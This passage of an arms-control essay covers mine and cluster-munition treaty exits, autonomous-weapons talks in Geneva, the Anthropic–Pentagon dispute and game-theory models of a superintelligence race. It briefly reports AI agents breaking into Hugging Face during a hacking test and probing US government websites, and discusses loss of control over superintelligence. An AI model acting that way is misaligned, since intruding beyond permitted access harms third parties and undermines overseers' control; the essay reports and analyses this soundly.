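Supporters say the treaty has restrained even countries that never signed it. In 1999 the campaign estimated that these countries held about 160 million mines, and it now thinks they may hold fewer than 50 million. However, about 105 million of that fall may come from a revised figure for China rather than from mines being destroyed. The campaign once put China's stock at 110 million, but China said in 2014 that it had fewer than five million, and it is unclear how China counted them.

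The trade in mines is better evidence. At least nine countries outside the treaty, including China, India and Russia, formally stopped exporting mines. Between 1999 and late 2024 the campaign never conclusively documented one government supplying another, although deminers in Afghanistan found Iranian mines made after Iran said it had stopped exporting them. The treaty doesn't explain all of this restraint, since the American export ban dated from 1992. President Biden broke with that ban in November 2024 by agreeing to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

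### The same method for cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs over a wide area. Many fail to explode at first and later injure people much as landmines do. When the consensus forum again failed to agree on a ban, Norway started a separate process in 2007, and governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. Lamberth and Scharre think the landmine campaign's success probably made this possible.

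Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counts 112 full members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions and reports no confirmed use by any of them. Mines Action Canada says that 42 members have destroyed all their declared stocks, which held 179 million bomblets. Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron* reports that recorded casualties rose from 314 in 2024 to 1,063 in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in the war, and neither has joined the convention.

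Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) credits the convention with creating a stigma that has influenced governments. For a while this seemed true even in the United States, where the Pentagon promised in 2008 to stop using most of its cluster munitions within ten years, and the last American manufacturer stopped making them in 2016. But the Pentagon dropped its deadline in 2017, and whatever stigma existed did not survive the war in Ukraine, where Washington began sending cluster shells in 2023. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that Israel signed a contract in September 2025 to make new cluster munitions for the United States.

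### The countries that left

Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, saying their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's government announced two weeks later that it would leave too, although its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat. The Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that no other humanitarian disarmament treaty has lost so many members.

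Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, according to The National, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028. Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, said that Poland would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat arose.

Military officers in some of these countries had recently seen little need for mines. In 2022 the Finnish military said that it did not consider them a critical capability. In January 2024 the Latvian armed forces advised against leaving the treaty, and their commander said that mines did little against armoured units and needed soldiers to watch them day and night. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that there was currently no need to leave, but three months later his minister recommended leaving. In the meantime the United States had opened talks with Russia and briefly stopped military aid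 to Ukraine, so doubts about American protection may have mattered more than any new evidence about mines.

Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the landmine campaign, thinks the governments wanted to show voters that they were doing something, and asks how a mine could stop a drone. But the fighting in Ukraine also gave the governments a reasonable argument for mines. Russian minefields badly slowed the Ukrainian counter-offensive in 2023, and antipersonnel mines make it dangerous to clear the antivehicle mines around them.

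Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first country to do so. Its government said it needed every effective weapon against a large Russian attack. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the convention, so the fact that only one country has left doesn't show that it is sturdier than the landmine treaty.

Ukraine cannot legally leave the Mine Ban Treaty during the war, because a withdrawal by a country in an armed conflict takes effect only when the conflict ends. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead. It argued that it had joined relying on security assurances that Russia gave in 1994, and that the invasion had fundamentally changed its circumstances. Roman Kostenko, a member of the Ukrainian parliament, said Ukraine could not stay bound by limits that its enemy did not accept.

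The landmine campaign replies that the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances" and has no provision for suspension. It argues that an invasion is exactly the kind of event the treaty was meant for. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has since made and used antipersonnel mines, including types that drones can drop. Simone Wisotzki, a German peace researcher, calls the European decisions a dangerous precedent that other members might follow in their own wars. None has done so yet, and Lebanon joined the treaty during a conflict.

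### What the exits do to the inevitability claim

The Mine Ban Treaty has lost five of its 167 members, or 3 per cent. That figure understates the problem, because most members have no neighbour likely to invade them and give up little by renouncing mines. Of the six NATO countries that border Russia, only Norway has stayed.

These cases support the pessimists' view that limits won't last. The five governments kept the ban for between about 12 and 22 years, through many changes of leadership, and then dropped it before anyone had attacked them. But Norway, which faces the same neighbour, kept the ban, and the Latvian and Estonian commanders had thought they could defend their countries without mines. It is therefore hard to argue that competition made the five withdrawals inevitable.

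Russia's absence from the treaty fits the view that rivals will not agree to limits, and most members are not each other's rivals. Greece and Turkey are among the exceptions. They nearly went to war over two uninhabited islets in 1996, but joined the treaty on the same day in 2003. Turkey then destroyed its stock, while Greece still had about 261,000 mines at the end of 2024, more than 16 years after its deadline for destroying them.

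The exits are weak evidence that compliance with the treaty cannot be checked. The five countries gave six months' notice, Ukraine announced what it was doing, and everybody knew that Russia was laying mines. Better inspections would not have helped, because Russia had never joined the treaty.

### Why some bans hold

Lamberth and Scharre explain the success or failure of arms control by asking whether governments want a limit and whether they can make it work. The desirability of a limit depends on how useful the weapon seems in war, compared with how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it seems. Its feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it without accidental violations, whether others can check, and how many countries have to take part. For these three weapons, the main factors look roughly like this:

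| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Military value** | Low or unproven | Moderate, but higher for a country that fears invasion | High against spread-out troops and vehicles |
| **Main objection** | Permanent blindness | Civilian victims for decades | Civilian victims during and after attacks |
| **Clarity of the rule** | Depends on what the designer intended | Total ban on mines that victims set off | Ban with a narrow technical exemption |
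| **Checking** | Intention is hard to prove | Stock reports and visible use | Stock reports and visible use |
| **Countries needed** | Few in 1995 | Many, since mines are cheap and simple | Many, since 18 outsiders make them or could |

The laser protocol has held best of the three, although its rule is the vaguest and Lamberth and Scharre generally favour simple, complete bans. This suggests that low military value matters more than clear drafting. The protocol also came early, and Lamberth and Scharre note that a weapon may be easier to ban before armies depend on it for defence. By 1997, when the landmine ban was signed, many armies had relied on landmines for half a century.

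They also stress reciprocity, the expectation that an enemy will answer a violation in kind. They cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. He concluded that one-sided restraint is rare. When Britain and France ratified the 1925 ban on gas, they agreed to observe it only against enemies who also did. The Mine Ban Treaty has no such exception, and requires Ukraine to hold back while Russia does not.

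These factors may not reliably predict which bans will hold, because a weapon's perceived value can change quickly. The Finnish military did not think mines were critical in 2022, but by 2025 the government wanted them back, although the mines had changed little. The perceived value of lasers could also change. Armies have begun to field powerful lasers to shoot down drones, which the protocol allows as long as the lasers were not designed to blind people.

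## Autonomous weapons and military AI

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Loosely, even a device as simple as an antipersonnel mine qualifies, because it explodes without anyone deciding to kill the person who steps on it. More capable autonomous weapons have existed for decades. The American Phalanx gun can shoot down missiles approaching a ship before its crew could react, and Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area and dives on enemy radars. AI lets engineers build weapons that recognise much less distinctive targets, such as a truck or a person.

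Diplomats have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, in the forum that banned blinding lasers but failed to ban landmines. U.S. officials have come to base their reasoning partly on the belief that rivals will build these weapons anyway.

### The American case against a ban

In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Its final report, in March 2021, advised the United States not to support a global ban on autonomous weapons. The commissioners thought that nobody had a definition clear enough to enforce, and that a broad one might outlaw systems American forces already used. They also knew of no way to verify a ban, so they expected any promises from Russia and China to be empty.

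This is a more careful argument than saying a race can't be stopped, because it depends on a specific claim about verification. But the commissioners also believed that well-tested autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war. Their vice-chairman, Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, said such weapons might make fewer mistakes than soldiers, and that America had a moral duty at least to find out.

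If Work is right, the United States might want autonomous weapons even if China and Russia gave them up. The situation would then be closer to deadlock than to a stag hunt, and better inspections would make little difference. It is hard to tell how much the commission's advice depended on fear of rivals and how much on the appeal of the weapons themselves.

The commissioners did support narrower limits. They wanted the United States, Russia and China each to declare that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. They also recommended common testing standards and research into verification.

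### What the three powers say and build

The Pentagon issued its main rules on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised them in 2023. They require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to switch on a machine that chooses its own targets, so the requirement does not ban such machines, though people often read it that way. Most new weapons of this kind needed approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary could waive these reviews in an urgent case.

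In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whom the Trump administration calls the secretary of war, issued an AI strategy that put much more weight on speed. He described military AI as a race and wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. He also told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that on 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

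American forces also use AI to suggest targets that people then approve. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*, citing The Guardian, reports that the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war. These strikes were not necessarily autonomous, since a person may still make the decision when software recommends a target.

The United States has produced autonomous systems more slowly than talk of a race suggests. In 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. By the deadline it had reportedly received only hundreds.

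China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would have covered almost nothing. A weapon had to meet all five criteria: it was lethal, worked without any human involvement from start to finish, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately, and learned in ways that went beyond what people expected. A drone that its operators could recall would therefore have been exempt. The analyst Elsa Kania pointed out that the Chinese air force advertised a contest for autonomous drone swarms in the same week.

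In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, but its unacceptable category still looked much like the 2018 definition. Chinese companies have advertised armed drones as able to carry out attacks autonomously. Advertising doesn't show that the drones work as described or that the Chinese army would use them that way, and China has not fought a war in which outsiders could observe either.

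Russia's statements match its weapons programme more closely. Its diplomats have said for years that the existing laws of war are enough and no new treaty is needed. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets using an American-designed Nvidia processor. The claim comes from Russia's enemy and does not cover how often the drone chooses its own targets.

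### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

Most attack drones in Ukraine began as remote-controlled aircraft. A pilot watches video from the drone and steers it into a target, so an enemy who jams the radio link can make the drone miss. Engineers on both sides responded by adding software that takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone keeps following the image even if it loses contact.

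Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that this kind of guidance could raise the chance of a hit from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If so, an army would need only one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. The parts are small and cheap, and many come from ordinary electronics.

A drone that follows a tank is not fully autonomous if its pilot chose the target, but the same camera and processor could run software that attacks the first tank it recognises. RBC-Ukraine reports that operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one, though manufacturers expect people to keep deciding whether to strike. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already been used in some cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

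The war in Ukraine is the best evidence on autonomous weapons for those who think weapons races are inevitable. Jamming made autonomy useful, both armies were losing soldiers every day, and neither could wait for a treaty. There is less pressure, however, to let machines choose their own targets. An operator who has already chosen a target gains little by letting the machine choose again. Full autonomy is more useful when jamming starts before the drone has found anything, or when there are too many drones for the available operators.

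### Google's pledge and Anthropic's two limits

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir.

Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI research, and James Manyika, another senior executive, said there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that supports national security. They argued that the world had changed, not that the promise had been wrong when Google made it. That reasoning would apply to any company in a democracy that expected authoritarian governments to build the same technology.

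Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, accepted much of this reasoning but kept two limits. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account from a court filing. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it asked to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

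Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were too unreliable to control them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance because he thought it incompatible with democratic values. He also wrote that democracies needed AI to defeat their autocratic adversaries, so he was not rejecting the race itself.

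Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but objected to a private company deciding how the armed forces could use something they had bought. By this account, the two sides disagreed less about autonomous weapons than about who should set the limits. The Pentagon's refusal to put both limits in the contract gave Anthropic some reason to doubt that account.

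In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, barring military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August, ruling that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by its contract.

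Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the panel had extended a law meant for hostile foreign actors to every government contractor. The government asked the court to refuse on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

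OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days of the February dispute. The contract language it published ruled out using its AI to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. That limit could weaken if the Pentagon changed its policy. As with Maven, the Pentagon still had a supplier after one company refused. But a company that refuses a customer is in a different position from a government that holds back while its rival arms, so this is weak evidence about whether the United States and China could agree on limits.

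### Any country can block a treaty

The Geneva talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and works by consensus. Consensus keeps the great powers in the talks, because nobody can outvote them, but it also limits any treaty to what the least willing of them will accept.

The UN General Assembly works by majority vote, and its resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed easily. In its disarmament committee, 164 countries voted in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. In October 2026, 163 did, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support stayed fairly steady even though the first resolution mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and the latest called for negotiations. But the resolutions are not binding, and the United States voted for the first two and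 against the third.

In Geneva, a group of government experts spent three years drafting the elements of a possible agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the text they adopted on 5 September. The text includes a description of lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that complying with international law requires human judgment and control, and restricts systems that cannot comply.

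After Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes, the final text left out weapon design and development, ethical considerations, and any mention of whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable. RBC-Ukraine adds that the American and Russian delegations removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Without these provisions, an agreement would focus more on the result armies must achieve than on how to build weapons that achieve it.

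By then 76 countries supported negotiating a binding treaty. Seventy of them were members of the convention, making up 55 per cent of its membership, well short of consensus.

The members' review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate then shrank. Early in the week, most members backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the proposal no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

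Members therefore agreed to spend two years working out an instrument. The experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

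Løvold, whose group Lex International campaigns for a treaty, blames both Washington and Moscow. But diplomats quoted by The Guardian said that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. According to Antena 3, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement.

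China and Ukraine were among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. China may have risked little by doing so, since its diplomats could expect Russia to block the protocol and could still argue for a narrow definition. Ukraine's openness is more surprising, because autonomous guidance is helping it fight a war.

The result supports the view that rivals will not agree to limits, at least for now. It is less clear that mutual fear caused the refusal. Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept any negotiations, which would rule out even a treaty with good verification.

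Some observers and former officers now want to take the issue out of the consensus forum, as supporters of the landmine treaty did in 1996. If all 100 or so states that support a treaty were members of the convention, they would make up about 78 per cent of its members, enough to win under the two-thirds rule used at the landmine talks in Oslo. But a treaty without Russia and the United States would not restrain two of the countries most likely to use these weapons. It might discourage others from buying them and would give victims and campaigners a standard to cite.

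### From Lima to Shenzhen

While the diplomats argued in Geneva, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. "SI", for superintelligence, is the administration's name for AI. Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

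Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a more general account. According to Rediff (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This account describes a proposal by Xi and does not mention military decisions.

Two years earlier, in Lima, Xi and President Biden had affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement and notes that the official Chinese summary made the same point.

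| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions made with AI |
| **American account** | Written White House statement | Bessent's television interview |
| **Chinese account** | Same point in the official summary | General remark about human control of AI |
| **Means of checking** | None | None announced |

The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the one in Lima, but its requirements are much less clear. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode might break the rule if humans must be involved in every military decision, whereas a rule covering only "major" actions could let a swarm choose its own targets once a general had ordered the attack. Bessent also said the agreement meant that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement, which is already true of nearly every operation.

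TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. In Geneva that week, American diplomats mentioned the leaders' discussions but still would not accept a binding treaty. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that the United States had to stay ahead. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", Frudd reports.

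Both statements suggest that rivals can find a shared interest, but they are weaker evidence that rivals will give up something valuable, since no president or general secretary wants a computer to start a nuclear war on its own. Neither statement includes Russia.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Two drones can look identical even if only one of them needs a person to approve each attack. A technician could add or remove that requirement with a software update, and the update could go to thousands of drones at once. An inspector who confirmed that a drone needed approval would therefore learn little about whether it would still need it the next day.

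The methods used to verify limits on missiles don't transfer easily to autonomous weapons. Because warheads were hidden inside missiles, SALT II counted every missile of a type that had been tested with several warheads as carrying several. A similar rule for autonomous drones would have to count almost any drone with a camera, a processor and a bomb. Test bans on hydrogen bombs or multiple warheads were attractive because the tests could be detected from far away. A drone attacking a target on a test range looks the same whether or not a person triggered the attack, and engineers can do much of the testing in simulation.

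Inspectors could learn more by reading the code, but the transparency–security trade-off is severe here. Anyone who knows how a weapon recognises a tank may be able to disguise a tank from it. This is one reason Vaynman and Volpe prefer limits on use.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists, proposed a partial solution in 2013. Each weapon would keep a sealed record of every attack, including its sensor data and its operator's orders. A computer would turn the record into a short code, called a hash, and send only the hash to an international body. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the weapon, but any later change to the record would produce a different hash. After a suspicious attack, the government could open that one record to show that a person had ordered the attack.

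The scheme could prove that nobody had altered a record, but a government could still keep weapons that made no records. A genuine record also would not show whether the operator had thought about the decision. A 2024 study from Georgetown University reported that an American army corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with a staff of about 20. That leaves 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. Some targets need little thought, but a tired officer could approve hundreds of the machine's suggestions without judging any of them.

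### Limits that need less checking

A rule about targets avoids some of these problems. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects nobody can predict. Armies could still use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars or tanks. Investigators could examine wreckage, victims and video after an attack, as they do with mines. They might often struggle to tell whether an operator had chosen the victim, but a large stock of weapons built to target people would be hard to explain away. Armies would give up more under the rule as soldiers spread out and abandoned their vehicles, as they have in Ukraine.

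Human control of nuclear weapons might hold without verification, because each government has its own reasons to keep it. The main threat to that control is fear of a surprise attack that kills the leadership. In the 1980s, that fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, a system designed to pass on launch orders if its leaders were dead. A small crew in a bunker still had to make the final decision. A government that became more afraid might remove such a crew, and its rivals probably wouldn't know. Measures that protect leaders and communications may therefore do more to preserve human control than another declaration would.

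Careful testing also benefits the country that does it. In 2003 American Patriot batteries mistook a British aircraft and an American one for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. An army has good reason to avoid such mistakes whether or not its rival does, so governments could share testing standards without showing each other their code. The incentive weakens when governments think speed matters more than reliability, as Hegseth's strategy suggests. At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles that included testing, and the United States and China were not among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the governments' position as a prisoner's dilemma.

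Rivals can also agree on what to do when something goes wrong. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years when, in 1972, the two navies agreed on rules for manoeuvring at close quarters and on signals to announce what they were doing. Officers met every year to review incidents. Neither side had to reveal how its weapons worked, and each could see for itself whether the other kept the rules.

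The defence researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed something similar for autonomous ships and aircraft. Governments could agree on how such craft should behave near each other, mark areas where they would not operate, and warn a rival quickly if one of their own malfunctioned. A government could still claim that a deliberate attack was a software fault. A warning would therefore be most believable if it came before the rival had noticed anything, and if the government then stopped using the other craft that ran the same software.

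## The race to build frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other companies make frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic did not design its model, Claude, as a weapon, and sells it to ordinary businesses as well as to governments. Many people in the industry and in government expect frontier models to lead to superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Some also expect the first country that has superintelligence to dominate the others, which gives them a reason to hurry.

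### Promises and pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The usual reasoning is that a careful company that stops alone lets a careless one take the lead. But if every company adopted this rule, none would have to pause in a close race, even if all of them thought their safeguards inadequate.

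Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work that summer despite being in a close race. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites.

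These pauses are weak evidence against the idea that competitors never stop. Each company acted alone, mostly because its own systems had misbehaved, which is bad for business in any industry. The summer pauses lasted only weeks and covered only part of the companies' work.

In July, employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, though he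 pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

Mahmood (2026), in the newspaper column *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, describes the companies as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, because none of them wants to slow down alone while it is spending heavily and preparing to sell shares. But that reluctance would also fit a stag hunt. The two games differ in whether a company would still race if it knew that the others had stopped. Amodei, Altman and Musk all said in public that they would like a slower pace, which is consistent with a stag hunt, but they might also say this if their companies were losing money and they wanted an excuse to spend less. Mahmood reports that Anthropic's leaked share-sale filing showed an operating loss of $8 billion for 2025.

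### What the governments did

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It calls for internal safety controls, an oversight team and outside audits but, as Mahmood points out, does not legally compel the companies to do any of this. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and CBS News quoted him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

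Beijing has shown no more interest in slowing down. In its latest five-year plan, it urges the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Some Americans regard China's call for international cooperation on AI rules as a trap. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that such rules would hurt the United States more, because China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements and using its power to avoid the costs. Trade deals are an imperfect guide to arms control, since a broken promise about tariffs rarely threatens anyone's survival, but the record Dodge and Hochberg describe is a fair reason to insist on verification.

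The two governments agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks does not count this as arms control, because it restrains neither country and includes no verification or enforcement. The better comparison is the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, which the Americans used to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. The United States and China need something similar. War on the Rocks reports that a false intelligence report written by AI nearly started a war between them in the spring of 2026.

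On 10 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the dialogue would cover testing advanced models before release, preserving human control and reporting serious incidents. VOA noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet. Nine days later, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi reached their loose understanding about military decisions. The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to build less AI.

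### Would a decisive weapon make rivals cooperate?

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI, before any other country. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for such a race is self-defeating. Advocates of the race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman reason from the same premises.

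The first premise is hard to satisfy. The improvement would have to be sudden, because if it were gradual, rivals could keep pace, or see what was coming and interfere. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since otherwise the loser could still threaten to destroy the winner's cities.

If both premises hold, other nuclear powers would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence and might attack its data centres before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons they might not attack. Rivals might not have noticed the threat, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might try to hide the project, but the enormous data centres it needs would be hard to conceal. Or rivals might think they could still win, in which case the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Tight security does not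 solve the problem, because preventing leaks that would help rivals keep up also gives them a reason to attack.

A country that avoided an attack would still have to control the AI it had built. If that AI could beat every army in the world, it could also beat the country's own, and sudden progress would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people who ran it enormous power, which they could use against their own country's courts and legislature as easily as against China.

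Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, as the text describes it, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That is why they say verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

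The weak point is the value of 0 for a state that holds back while its rival races. On their own premises, that state ends up at its rival's mercy, which they call the worst possible outcome. If that outcome is worth −100 instead, a government should hold back only if it is about 93 per cent sure that its rival will too. They could answer that a race is nearly as bad as losing one, because of the danger of war or an AI that nobody controls. If both racing is worth −90 and racing alone −80, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. The argument therefore depends on how much worse it is to lose the race than to run it, and they take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

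They also give an example that counts against cooperation. Suppose the United States is on the verge of superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead and either lose control or dominate the world. A government that cared only about survival would go ahead. Their case for cooperation is therefore much stronger while nobody is close to superintelligence.

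In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan starts from the opposite assumption. He models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would most like to advance in secret while the other pauses. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances in secret while the other pauses, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. He bases these payoffs on an assumed 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do.

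The figures are invented, but they show what separates the two papers. If the chance of catastrophe when one country advances rises above 34 per cent and nothing else changes, the secret advance is worth less than mutual restraint, and Gan's game becomes a stag hunt. Whether rivals want to cheat can therefore depend on how dangerous they think the technology is, and experts disagree widely about that.

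Another objection would remain even with better estimates. Katzke and Futerman treat governments as the players, but companies are building the models and expect to profit from them. Even if two governments both preferred not to race for superintelligence, their companies could still reach it by racing for customers. To prevent this, the governments would need to restrain their own industries as well as trust each other.

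### Should the leader extend its lead first?

Some American hawks would like a deal with China eventually, but on better terms than they could get now. Mahmood reports their argument that by some estimates American companies are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and China makes only about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States does. They think that if Washington closed the loopholes in its export controls, it could extend the lead to as much as two years, and China might then accept a deal for fear of a worse one later.

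This argument rests on the historical claim that rivals sign strategic arms treaties only at parity, or when the weaker side has concluded that it can't win. On this view, no treaty between unequal powers has ended the leader's advantage or constrained the other side's development. Four agreements provide a rough test of this claim.

| Agreement | Balance at the time | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty, 1922 | America had the strongest economy; Japan was far weaker | Japan got 60 per cent of the American battleship tonnage |
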